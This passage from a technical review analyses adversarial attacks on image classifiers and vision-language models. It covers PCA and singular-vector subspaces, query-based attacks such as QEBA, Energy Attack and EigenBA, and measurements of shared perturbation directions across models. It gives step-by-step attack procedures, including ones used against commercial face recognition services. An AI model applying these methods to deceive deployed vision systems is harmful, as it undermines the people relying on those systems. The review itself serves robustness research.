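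*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* describes an attack that is mathematically closer to PCA. It uses singular vectors of the weight matrices of the models it attacks, which are Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Unlike the attacks above, it uses the vectors with the smallest singular values. It pushes a layer's input towards directions that barely affect the layer's output, so that information about the image is lost. On Qwen2.5-VL, a score for the similarity between the model's descriptions before and after the attack fell 8% to 20% further than under the best competing attack. On Gemma 3, the extra drop was at most 0.8%. The attack needs the target's weights and 1,000 gradient steps for each image, so it doesn't help against a model whose weights are hidden.

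A perturbation computed on CLIP may also exploit peculiarities of CLIP. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) tries to remove the surrogate-specific parts of each gradient step, because they strengthen the attack on the surrogate but make it unreliable on other models. PCA on a single surrogate's gradients does not remove these parts. A peculiarity of the surrogate that affects many images in the same way gets a high eigenvalue, just as a weakness common to all models would.

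## Attacks that search the subspace with queries

An attacker who can query the target can use its outputs to search for a combination of components and their signs, instead of choosing them in advance. The components only need to span a subspace that contains a useful direction for each image. Most of the evidence about principal components on unseen image classifiers comes from these attacks.

### When a smaller search space helps

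Li and colleagues built their label-only attack, QEBA, on an existing attack called HopSkipJump. The attacker has one image to disguise and another that the target already puts in the class the attacker wants. Starting from the second image, the attacker first finds a point on the boundary of the wanted class and then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the gradient from the target's labels for 100 slightly perturbed copies of the current image.
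2. Move along the estimate, deeper into the wanted class.
3. Move back towards the image to be disguised, using a binary search to stop at the boundary.

The perturbation is the remaining difference from the disguised image, and it shrinks each round. HopSkipJump draws the random perturbations in step 1 from the whole input space, while QEBA draws them from a subspace.

The main theorem gives the expected cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the true one. For B queries in a subspace of n dimensions, it is about

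0.8 ρ √(B/n)

if the random perturbations are very small and perpendicular to each other. To see why, suppose first that the search covers all m input dimensions. Each query reveals only the sign of the gradient's component along one random direction, and the attacker adds up the directions after flipping those with a negative sign. If the gradient has length one and its components along the B directions are a₁, …, a_B, the cosine similarity is (|a₁| + … + |a_B|)/√B. Each |aᵢ| averages about 0.8/√m, so the expected similarity is 0.8√(B/m). In a subspace, the same reasoning gives the similarity to the gradient's projection, with n in place of m. The cosine between the projection and the full gradient is the overlap ρ, which supplies the remaining factor.

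Restricting the search improves the estimate if 0.8ρ√(B/n) is greater than 0.8√(B/m). B cancels, and the break-even point is

ρ = √(n/m).

For a subspace with a sixteenth of the input dimensions, ρ must therefore exceed 0.25.

Li and colleagues report reaching ρ = 0.5 with 9,408 of 150,528 dimensions, but they don't say which kind of subspace they used. With 100 queries, searching this subspace raises the expected similarity from about 0.02 to 0.04. They give 0.06 instead of 0.04, but the upper bound from their own theorem is 0.052, even with the factor of 0.8 raised to its maximum of 1. The increase to 0.04 is still useful, because matching it in the full space would take four times as many queries.

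The theorem covers the accuracy of each estimate but not the final perturbation. If the boundary is flat, a search confined to the subspace ends with a perturbation parallel to the gradient's projection. This perturbation is 1/ρ times as long as the shortest one in the full space, or twice as long when ρ = 0.5. An attacker with unlimited queries would therefore do better in the full space, and the restriction helps only while queries are scarce.

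### Principal components compared with smooth patterns

Li and colleagues tested their principal components and the two data-free subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions, against a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The five surrogates were other ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG16, WideResNet and GoogLeNet). Li and colleagues say the 280,000 images for the PCA came from ImageNet's validation set, but that set has only 50,000, so either the number or the source is probably wrong.

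They attacked 50 pairs of images and counted an attack as successful once the mean squared error between the disguised image and the original fell below a threshold. The table gives success rates for a threshold of 0.001, which corresponds to an l2 norm of 12.3, or a typical change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Search space | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
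| All input dimensions | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Enlarged low-resolution patterns | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| Low-frequency waves | 42% | 76% | 96% |
| Principal components | 36% | 74% | 98% |

The principal components more than doubled the success rate at 5,000 queries, but so did both subspaces that need no surrogate. The three succeeded on 18, 20 and 21 of 50 pairs (36%, 40% and 42%), and these differences are too small to rank them. With a threshold of 0.0001, the components succeeded on 20% of pairs after 10,000 queries, compared with 32% for enlarged patterns and 30% for waves, but all three were between 66% and 70% by 20,000 queries. On a classifier that recognises 100 people's faces, the components again did slightly worse at that threshold, with 90% success after 5,000 queries, compared with 96% for each smooth subspace and 76% for the unrestricted search.

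Li and colleagues' explanation, that they had too few gradients, is plausible for the later components, whose eigenvalues are likely to be close together, so that small sampling errors can mix up their directions. But the results fit equally well with the target's gradients being mostly smooth. If they are, PCA can do little more than recover smooth patterns, and more data would bring it level with the data-free subspaces but not ahead of them. Reporting ρ separately for each subspace, or repeating the PCA with fewer images, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

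The test favoured PCA in one respect, because the target and all five surrogates were ImageNet classifiers. The components might do worse for an attacker who knows less about the target's training data, whereas the smooth patterns don't depend on training data.

Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure. These accept only whole-number pixel values, and rounding can distort the tiny perturbations used to estimate the gradient. The attack therefore rounds each image before sending it and calculates the estimate from the perturbation that remains. All three subspaces gave smaller and smoother perturbations than the unrestricted search. On Face++, the unrestricted search still left a visible second pair of eyes on the face after more than 6,000 queries. Li and colleagues used only one pair of images per service, which is too few to determine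 which subspace is best.

### An autoencoder in place of PCA

In 2026, Liu and colleagues obtained larger gains by running HopSkipJump with directions from an autoencoder. On a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, the median l2 norm of the perturbations fell from 1.63 to 1.07, and the model's accuracy under perturbations of norm 2 fell from 39% to 20%. The median norm also fell from 2.05 to 1.40 on EfficientNet, from 2.64 to 0.82 on a bird classifier, and from 2.94 to 2.51 on a car classifier. Reducing the bird classifier's accuracy to 66% took fewer than 1,000 queries instead of about 10,000.

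The directions also improved other attacks. With Sign-Opt, another label-only attack, they reduced the median norm on the Vision Transformer from 5.57 to 1.71. With the score-based Bandits attack, they reduced the median on ImageNet from 10.55 to 4.00. They also helped against a bird classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, where the median under HopSkipJump fell from 2.95 to 0.88.

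Liu and colleagues compared the autoencoder with PCA on the same gradients, which they computed with a DenseNet-121 on 9,000 images. They kept 9,024 principal components, and the resulting attack did about as well as ordinary HopSkipJump. The autoencoder did much better, and adding the masked gradients to its training data improved it further. They conclude that PCA fails because, as a linear method, it can't capture the gradients' nonlinear structure.

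This was an unusually hard test for PCA. The 9,000 gradients span at most 9,000 dimensions, so at least 24 of the 9,024 components were arbitrary. The rest spanned everything the gradients did, including their noise, so PCA did not select the most common directions. By Li and colleagues' formula, if an attack does no better than unrestricted search, the overlap is about 0.24, the same as for a random subspace of that size. Keeping only the first few hundred components might have worked better.

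The result gives some support to the idea that Li and colleagues had too few gradients, since a PCA subspace built from 31 times as many clearly beat the unrestricted search. But the experiment also differed in averaging five surrogates and attacking a different model, so sample size may not be the only reason for the improvement.

The autoencoder's advantage may come from its decoder's design rather than from nonlinearity. The decoder starts from a small grid, doubles the grid's size four times, and applies small filters after each doubling. Even before training, this design tends to relate neighbouring pixels, whereas PCA treats every pixel as a separate coordinate and has to learn these relationships from the gradients. This could explain why the autoencoder needs so little data. On a bird classifier trained from scratch, ordinary HopSkipJump had a median norm of 1.81, compared with 0.72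 for an autoencoder trained on 1,000 images and 0.58 for one trained on 9,000.

Liu and colleagues didn't test an untrained decoder, low-frequency waves or enlarged patterns under HopSkipJump. Smooth patterns worked well for Li and colleagues, so without this comparison it is hard to say how much the surrogate contributed.

The results with mismatched images suggest that much of what the autoencoder learns is general. The table shows the median norm on the same bird classifier when the attacker trains the autoencoder on different image collections.

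| Images used to compute the gradients | Median l2 norm |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary HopSkipJump) | 1.81 |
| ImageNet | 0.58 |
| Caltech-101 (general objects) | 0.64 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.75 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.79 |

Photographs of faces gave 86% of the improvement that ImageNet photographs did, so the useful directions can't depend much on the subject of the images. The choice of images mattered more for the Vision Transformer. When Liu and colleagues switched from ImageNet to Caltech-101, the median norm rose from 1.07 to 1.35, which erased half the original gain. The Vision Transformer's median also varied with the surrogate, from 1.24 for a ResNet-50 to 1.32 for a DenseNet-121 and 1.43 for an Inception V3.

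### Repeating patches and coloured squares

An attacker who sees the target's scores can skip estimating the gradient and keep any change that helps. Square Attack does this without a surrogate. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes the l-infinity version. The attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour channel by the full limit. Each query then tries a square of a single random colour at a random position, and the attack keeps the square if it brings the target closer to an error.

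Shi and colleagues use the same kind of search in Energy Attack, but replace the plain squares with the principal components of small patches of a surrogate's perturbations. Once the attacker has these components and their eigenvalues, the attack on the target runs as follows:

1. Start with random vertical stripes, as in Square Attack.
2. Draw one component at random, with a probability proportional to its eigenvalue.
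3. Repeat the component in a grid that fills a large square. Set every entry to plus or minus the permitted limit according to its sign, and reverse the whole pattern half of the time.
4. Put this pattern at a random position in the current perturbation, replacing what was there, and query the target. Keep the change if it narrows the gap between the highest score and the second highest.
5. If the change doesn't help any image in the batch, halve the number of repetitions on each side. Once the pattern can't shrink further this way, use pieces of 3 by 3 pixels cut from a single component.

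Shi and colleagues chose these probabilities so that PCA on many patches drawn this way would return the original components and eigenvalues. This no longer holds exactly after step 3, because taking the sign of each entry changes the patch's direction.

The attacks used components from two CIFAR-10 classifiers against ImageNet classifiers, so the surrogates and targets differed in image size, classes and training data. One surrogate was an ordinary ResNet34, and the other was an adversarially trained ResNet18. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range and send up to 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 images. They succeeded on at least 99.5% of images in every case, so they differed mainly in the mean number of queries.

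| Target | Square Attack | Energy Attack, adversarially trained surrogate | Energy Attack, ordinary surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 24 | 13 | 18 |
| ResNet18 | 34 | 20 | 26 |
| Inception V3 | 207 | 91 | 201 |
| Vision Transformer | 125 | 125 | 225 |

With the adversarially trained surrogate, Energy Attack needed less than half as many queries as Square Attack on Inception V3, but the same number on the Vision Transformer. With the ordinary surrogate, its advantage on Inception V3 almost disappeared, and it needed 80% more queries than Square Attack on the Vision Transformer. The benefit therefore depends on the surrogate, and plain squares are already close to the best option on some targets.

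The medians show an effect that is hard to see in the means. On Inception V3, the median was 45 queries for Square Attack, 4 for Energy Attack with the ordinary surrogate, and 1 with the adversarially trained surrogate. A median of 1 means that the first query was enough for at least half of the images. The initial stripes can't account for this, because Square Attack uses them too. In Energy Attack's first query, however, the repeated component covers nearly the whole image, so a repeating pattern drawn without any feedback from the target was enough to fool it on these images. Shi and colleagues didn't test repeating textures designed without a surrogate, so it isn't clear whether the pattern had to come from PCA.

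Another experiment tested whether the components exploit weaknesses of one model or more general patterns. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet34, Square Attack needed 566 queries on average, while Energy Attack needed 50 with the ResNet34's own components and 88 with components from the adversarially trained ResNet18. With components from LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits, Energy Attack needed 98 queries, which still achieved 91% of the full reduction. Most of the advantage over Square Attack therefore didn't come from anything specific to the target, its architecture or its training images.

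In the same experiment on the digit network, Square Attack needed 123 queries and the network's own components needed 27. Components from the adversarially trained ResNet18 needed 36, but those from the ordinary ResNet34 needed 129, so they had no advantage over Square Attack. Shi and colleagues find that small patches from different networks resemble each other more when one of the networks is adversarially trained, which may be why the ResNet18 components worked better.

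These attacks need dozens or hundreds of queries and QEBA needs thousands, but that doesn't make them better, because the conditions differ. Energy Attack uses the target's scores and succeeds with any wrong label, while QEBA uses only the target's labels and must produce a particular one. Mahmood and Rathbun stress that success rates are comparable only between attacks that work under the same conditions.

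### Directions recomputed for each image

The subspaces described so far are the same for every image. An attacker who has the surrogate during the attack can instead compute directions for each image and update them as the perturbation grows.

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) uses the gradients of several surrogates without PCA. At each step, the attacker picks one surrogate at random, computes its loss gradient at the current image, and sends two queries to the target to measure how its score changes along that direction. The attack also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate before each gradient is computed. This makes the gradient slightly different each time, so a few surrogates can provide more directions.

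Before testing surrogates, Yan and colleagues tried random subspaces on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 input dimensions. Once the subspace had more than about 500 dimensions, adding more made little difference to the number of queries or the failure rate. This agrees with Li and colleagues' formula for random subspaces. Gradients from up to nine surrogates gave much lower failure rates than the same number of random directions.

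On Inception V3, Subspace Attack needed 462 queries on average and failed on 1.1% of images. The Bandits attack, which uses the same search method without a surrogate, needed 887 and failed on 4.2%. Bandits already used smoothness in this test, since it created its perturbations at 50 by 50 pixels and enlarged them. The surrogates' gradients therefore provided a benefit beyond this form of smoothness.

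However, a better search method can help more than a surrogate. In a comparison by Shi and colleagues, Square Attack needed fewer queries on average than Subspace Attack on three of the four targets: 24 versus 104 on VGG16, 34 versus 51 on ResNet18, and 125 versus 344 on the Vision Transformer. Subspace Attack needed fewer only on Inception V3, with 174 versus 207.

Yan and colleagues also varied the surrogates' training data. Without dropout, attacks needed 59 queries on average when the surrogates were trained on the same 50,000 images as a CIFAR-10 target. They needed 239 with surrogates trained on 10,000 separate images, and 519 with surrogates trained on 2,000. The first attacks may have needed fewer queries because the surrogates shared the target's training data or because they had more data. Dropout helped most when data was scarce. With 2,000 images, it reduced the failure rate from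 9.6% to 0.3%.

EigenBA, the attack in Zhou, Cui and colleagues' *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020), is closer to PCA because it uses singular vectors. It computes the Jacobian of one of the surrogate's hidden layers at the current image and keeps the leading right singular vectors, the directions that change the layer's output most. It tries these directions in order. For each one, it subtracts a small step from the image and keeps the change if the target's score for the correct class falls. Otherwise, it tries adding the step. After going through the chosen directions, it recomputes the Jacobian at the perturbed image. Khrulkov and Oseledets's hidden-layer attack also used singular vectors of Jacobians, but it stacked the Jacobians of many images to find one fixed perturbation.

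Zhou and colleagues prove that these directions are the most efficient choice if the target's output is some function of the surrogate's hidden layer and the attacker knows nothing about which way that function slopes. The surrogate's labels and final layer don't matter, so the attack also works with a surrogate that recognises different classes.

The most informative comparison is with SimBA-DCT, which uses the same add-or-subtract search but takes its directions from low-frequency waves. The table gives the mean number of queries over all attacked images, with the mean l2 norm of successful perturbations in brackets.

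| Surrogate | Target | Low-frequency waves | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 436 (0.57) | 99 (0.47) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 933 (3.10) | 518 (3.62) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Inception V3, ImageNet | 2,169 (4.25) | 1,356 (4.63) |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | ResNet-50, WebVision | 1,068 (4.35) | 861 (4.41) |

The WebVision target recognised 1,000 classes, none of which the surrogate shared. In all four cases, Zhou and colleagues needed fewer queries with the surrogate than with waves. This is stronger evidence that white-box access helps than the results of Li and colleagues, because the two attacks search in the same way and the waves are already smooth. The saving in queries also shrinks as the models become less alike, from 77% in the first row to 19% in the last, which would be expected if the singular vectors capture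 something that related models share.

The advantage is less certain for two reasons. On the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the singular vectors gave perturbations 17% longer than the waves did, and an attack that takes larger steps usually needs fewer queries. The singular vectors also benefit from smoothness, because Zhou and colleagues average the Jacobian over blocks of neighbouring pixels to speed up the decomposition. The resulting directions therefore combine the surrogate's information with a low-resolution pattern.

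An attack can need more queries with a poor surrogate than with none. Zhou and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using copies of it with a random share of the weights set to zero. The attack needed 88 queries with the intact copy, 195 with 30% of the weights removed, and 700 with half removed. It needed 440 with low-frequency waves, which require no surrogate.

A surrogate helps in EigenBA but brought no benefit over smooth patterns in QEBA. One possible reason is that PCA over many images keeps only what their gradients have in common, which may be largely smoothness, while a Jacobian computed at one image keeps details that matter for that image. EigenBA also uses scores while QEBA uses only labels, so a direct test would need to use both kinds of direction in the same attack.

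Zheng and colleagues also found, in a broader benchmark that includes 29 query-based attacks, that surrogates reduce both the number of queries and the size of the perturbation that score-based attacks need. This supports using a surrogate, but not PCA in particular.

### A subspace made from photographs

*Spanning Attack* finds perpendicular directions that span a set of 1,000 unlabelled photographs, then draws the random directions of an existing attack from that span. It needs no surrogate and no perturbations. The idea comes from a proof that, for nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, the shortest adversarial perturbation is always a weighted sum of training examples. It is not known whether this is also true of neural networks.

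On a ResNet-50, this change reduced the mean number of queries from 590 to 330 for RGF, a score-based attack, and from 2,392 to 1,053 for Sign-OPT. Both attacks also succeeded slightly more often. The 1,000 photographs came from ImageNet, but photographs from another collection, Flickr8k, worked just as well, with a mean of 318 queries for RGF. A random subspace of the same size raised the mean to 654, so the benefit came from the photographs and not from having fewer dimensions.

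The photographs probably capture only a small part of the target's gradient. By Li and colleagues' formula, a 1,000-dimensional subspace can halve the number of queries if its overlap with the gradient is 0.12, compared with 0.08 for a random subspace. The formula describes label-only attacks, so it is only a rough guide to RGF, but it shows that a subspace can be useful even if it captures little of the target's gradient.

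An attack confined to the photographs' 800 principal components with the largest singular values surprisingly needed more queries (354) than one using the full span (330). An attack confined to the 800 with the smallest singular values needed only 299. The two sets share 600 components, so the difference comes from the 200 at each end. The strongest components of photographs are usually broad gradations of light and colour, and the attack did better without them. The smoothest patterns are therefore not always the best, although *Spanning Attack* doesn't test low-frequency waves or components from a surrogate in the same search.

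## Comparisons of components from different models

A successful attack is only indirect evidence that two models share directions. Researchers with access to both models can test this more directly by computing each model's directions and measuring the angles between the two sets.

### Measures of similarity

The simplest comparison takes the cosine of the angle between the two models' first components, then between their second components, and so on. A component's sign is arbitrary, so only the cosine's absolute value matters. It is 1 if the two components lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular.

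Paired cosines can be low even when two models' components span the same subspace. Suppose one model's first two components are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the other's are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Both paired cosines are 0, but the components span the same plane, so an attacker searching that plane could use either model. Such swaps are likely when two eigenvalues are nearly equal. If two models shared a 100-dimensional subspace but their components were randomly rotated within it, a typical paired cosine would be only 0.08.

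Principal angles avoid this problem. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of A and B are the two models' components, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB. In the example, both singular values are 1.

The largest cosine alone gives little information about the rest of the subspace. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) used principal angles to compare subspaces that carry information about people's identity in image encoders. It fitted the subspaces on two different datasets, found largest cosines of at least 0.9977, and concluded that the subspaces are universal across datasets. But two 50-dimensional subspaces could share one direction exactly and be perpendicular in the other 49.

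The overlap ρ between the target's gradient and the surrogate's subspace is more useful to an attacker than either measure, because it can be high even when the two models' subspaces differ. Principal angles also weight every direction equally, whereas the attacker mainly needs the directions to which the target is most sensitive.

All three measures need a random baseline. For two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 150,528-dimensional space, a typical principal-angle cosine is about 0.02, and the expected value of ρ² is 0.0003. A measured ρ² of 0.01 would therefore be about 30 times the random level, even though it would look like zero on a chart from 0 to 1.

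Two models can share a perturbation subspace even if their gradients at each image have low similarity. Suppose the models have the same 100 gradients, but each gradient belongs to a different image in the second model. The two gradients at each image could be perpendicular, yet PCA would return identical components.

### Components of small patches

Shi and colleagues compared principal components across images, using patches of white-box perturbations from six models. Three were CIFAR-10 classifiers: an ordinary ResNet34, a ResNet18 adversarially trained with PGD, and a WideResNet28 adversarially trained with TRADES. The others were a fully connected network trained on MNIST, and a VGG16 and a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet. For patches 5, 15 and 28 pixels wide, they kept the top third of components by eigenvalue and plotted the cosine between every pair of components from different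 models. They also included patches from random noise and from randomly coloured squares.

The similarity between models was clearest for the smallest patches and fell to the level of random noise as the patches grew. A patch of 28 by 28 pixels covers a whole MNIST image and most of a CIFAR-10 image. Shi and colleagues believe this decline explains why local patterns transfer between models, while attacks that try to transfer the pattern of an entire perturbation do poorly.

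However, the fading could partly come from measuring cosines between individual components. A colour patch 28 pixels wide has 2,352 coordinates, so a third of its components is 784. If two models shared exactly the same 784-dimensional subspace but their components were randomly rotated within it, a typical cosine would be 0.03, which is hard to tell apart on a heatmap from the 0.02 expected for unrelated directions. Adding up the squared cosines in each row would separate the two cases, because the sum would be 1 for a shared subspace and about a third for a random one. Shi and colleagues don't report these sums.

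Components from the adversarially trained models matched those of other models best. Between the two adversarially trained networks, the high cosines lay along the diagonal of the heatmap, so the components agreed in order as well as in direction. For the ordinary models, the high cosines were scattered across the heatmap. Some scatter is compatible with a shared subspace, but it means the order of the directions differs between models. The order matters for Energy Attack, which uses the eigenvalues to set how often it tries each component.

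The coloured squares also strongly resembled the components of some models, although they are made without using any model. Components of small patches might match even if two models never have similar perturbations for the same image. If perturbations have similar statistics everywhere in an image, PCA on patches from all positions gives components close to waves, as in the radio example with random time shifts. Two models' components would then match if their perturbations contained similar amounts of each frequency.

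Shi and colleagues then tested whether the similarity requires training. They computed patch components for two versions each of a fully connected network and a LeNet. One version was untrained, with random weights, and the other was trained on MNIST images with randomly assigned labels. They designed the attack to change each network's own prediction, since the correct label had no meaning for these networks.

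The pair trained on random labels had more similar components than the untrained pair, which shared little. Their components also resembled those of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, so some similarity can appear without learning correct labels. Architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained networks had the same architectures but shared little. Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the patterns are "intrinsic to vision architectures". They tested only one pair of networks in each condition and acknowledge that they have no theory of why the similarity arises.

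### Models of the visual brain

Comparisons at single images are less favourable for ordinary networks. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) studied models that predict activity in the human visual system. Each model uses linear regression on a pretrained network's features for an image to predict the responses of voxels, which are small volumes of brain tissue measured in a scanner. The voxels were in regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes.

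They built these models from 14 standard networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models, and from several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. The standard models predicted the brain's responses about equally well. If they relied on the same features, a small change to the input that shifts one model's prediction should shift the others' too.

The first test used perturbations made with one gradient step on a source model, with an l2 norm of 5 for pixel values between 0 and 1. After adjusting for pixel scale, this is about two thirds of the norm of 2,000 used in the CaffeNet experiments. Perturbations from a standard model strongly changed that model's prediction for the average response of 50 voxels but had little effect on other standard models or on robustified ones. Perturbations from robustified models transferred better, though they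 still worked best on the model they came from.

A single step tests only one direction, and two models might share other sensitive directions. McNeal and Ratan Murty therefore computed the Jacobian of the 50 predicted responses with respect to the pixels. Its right singular vectors, in order, are the directions that change the whole pattern of responses most. They kept the top k and compared the resulting subspaces between models in three ways:

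- the absolute cosine between the two leading singular vectors
- the squared length of one model's leading vector after projection onto the other model's subspace, which is ρ² with that vector in place of the gradient
- the average cosine of the principal angles

Because k was 50, the number of voxels, each subspace contained every direction that affects any prediction to first order. Even so, all three measures were low for standard models, and the cosine between leading vectors was near zero. The robustified models' subspaces overlapped more with each other but aligned only modestly with those of standard models.

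The principal angles are stronger evidence against shared directions than paired cosines alone would be, because they don't change when the singular vectors are rotated within their subspace. But the study compares the subspaces at individual images, so it doesn't test whether PCA over many images would find common components. It also gives no random baseline for the subspace measures, and a small overlap can still be far above chance. The robustified models all had the same architecture and differed mainly in the strength of their adversarial training, which may account for some of their agreement.

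### Standard and robust classifiers

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also varied the architecture. It compared four standard ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) with four adversarially trained classifiers of the same types. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, while ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers.

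Their measure replaces each entry of the loss gradient at an image with 0 if its magnitude is at most 0.00001, and otherwise with +1 or −1 according to its sign. The similarity between two models is the cosine between the resulting maps, averaged over 100 images that all the classifiers label correctly. Unlike an ordinary gradient cosine, it gives every entry above the threshold the same weight. A positive value requires the signs to agree more often than not, so sensitivity to the same object would not by itself give two models an average score above zero.

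The similarity between components was near zero for every pair of models that included a standard classifier, and positive for every pair of robust classifiers. Robust classifiers with different architectures had more similar components than a standard and a robust ResNet-50 did. The agreement in the brain study therefore probably doesn't depend on using a single architecture.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the robust classifiers with PGD, changing each pixel value by up to 4 out of 255. The table gives success rates on images that all the models classified correctly before the attack. The diagonal shows the rates for models attacked with their own gradients.

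| Surrogate (robust) | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

The average transfer rate was 5.8%, compared with 2.8% for perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 against the other three standard classifiers. The absolute difference is small, but robust classifiers are hard to fool even with white-box access. The transfer rate averaged about 18% of the target's white-box rate. Between the two versions of ResNet-50, the rate was only 0.4% from standard to robust and 5.6% from robust to standard.

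The same pattern appeared in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, when Wang and colleagues changed only its image encoder. Perturbations computed with the standard encoder, CLIP, almost never fooled the model when it used a robust encoder. Perturbations computed with FARE, a robust encoder, succeeded on 11.6% of questions when the model used SimCLIP, another robust encoder. This was close to the white-box rate of 12.8% for perturbations computed with SimCLIP itself.

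Other recent work supports the asymmetry. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates were consistently better for transfer attacks within and between convolutional networks and vision transformers. In *PubDef* (2023), a CIFAR-10 classifier learned to resist perturbations computed on public models from four groups. It was 88.6% accurate under the best transfer attack. Accuracy fell only to 83.4% when the standard models were left out of training, but to 60.1% when models adversarially trained under an l2 limit were left out instead. So learning to resist the other groups' perturbations protected the classifier against those of standard models more than against those of the l2 group.

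*Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum overlap between two models' subspaces, each made up of the directions that change that model's output probabilities most. The proof requires that the two models behave similarly near the image and that there is a clear gap between the eigenvalues inside and outside the chosen subspace. The first condition assumes much of the similarity that an attacker would hope to find. Standard models had low overlap in the brain study, which suggests that they may often fail to meet these conditions.

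### The 25 shared dimensions reported in 2017

The idea that models share a space of adversarial directions is much older. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated the dimension of that space for individual inputs. They found as many perpendicular perturbations as they could that each fooled the source model, then counted how many also fooled a second model.

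Their method relies on the fact that the squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Therefore, at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, and this maximum can always be reached if 1/α² is a whole number no larger than the input's dimension. For example, 25 directions can each have a cosine of 0.2.

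On MNIST, with perturbations of l2 norm 5, an average of 44.28 directions per input fooled a fully connected source network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a deeper target network. Random perturbations from the space these directions spanned fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. With two convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the source and only 2.24 transferred.

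For the same models, the figure of about 25 dimensions changes with the allowed perturbation size. If a flat decision boundary is at distance 1, a perturbation of length 5 reaches it when its cosine with the boundary's normal is 0.2, which allows up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions. A perturbation of length 10 needs a cosine of only 0.1, which allows up to 100.

The result also doesn't show that the models share 25 separate weaknesses, because all the directions are built around one gradient. They would all transfer to a target that had exactly the same gradient as the source but nothing else in common with it. The method computes new directions for each input, so the result doesn't measure how many principal components an attacker could reuse on other inputs.

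Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, cite this result to explain why attacks transfer between models with overlapping subspaces. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, also cite the 25 dimensions, but think mapping the subspaces of real models is likely infeasible. They recommend comparing the models' internal representations instead, as a proxy for the overlap.

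Tramèr and colleagues also found a shared direction that requires no surrogate model. They tested classifiers that distinguish handwritten threes from sevens, shifting each image by a norm of 4 along the difference between the average three and the average seven. Accuracy fell from at least 98% to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic one, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional network. An attacker can compute this direction from labelled images alone, as with the cluster centres in Frei and colleagues' theorem.

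But accurate, vulnerable models don't always share adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues added two pixels to the same images, whose signs matched in sevens and differed in threes. A quadratic model can use this clue, but a linear model can't. Both models remained vulnerable to small perturbations, but perturbations made for one didn't fool the other. On the original images, the transfer rate had been above 60%.

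### Why perturbations transfer despite weak similarity

Gradients of different image classifiers are often almost perpendicular. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) measured an average cosine of 0.024 between the gradients of surrogates and unseen models. Its attack, designed to find weaknesses common to several surrogates, raised the average only to 0.032.

Such a small cosine can be enough if the perturbation is much longer than the shortest one that works. If the boundary is flat, the required length is the distance to the boundary divided by the cosine. The earlier estimate of this distance for CaffeNet was about 52, so a perturbation with a cosine of 0.024 would need a length of about 2,200. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4 gives a norm of 1,552, which is too short, while changing every value by 16 gives 6,208, which is long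 enough. Random noise, with a typical cosine of 0.0026, would need a length of about 20,000, which is more than either change provides.

Tramèr and colleagues found that, along adversarial directions on MNIST, the source model's decision boundary was 1.64 from the input on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 from the source's. Even when the target was adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63. A perturbation of norm 5 goes well past both boundaries, so it can transfer without pointing in the best direction for either model.

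Perturbation size had a similar effect on the robust classifiers in the 2026 study. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit from 4/255 to 16/255, the average transfer rate between these classifiers rose from 5.8% to 37.2%. At the higher limit, perturbations from the robust Swin-B fooled the standard classifiers on 78.5% of images, although the similarity between robust and standard models was near zero. Wang and colleagues think success at this limit may reflect general damage to the image rather than shared directions. They didn't test random noise or smooth patterns of the same size, which would have shown how much damage any large perturbation does.

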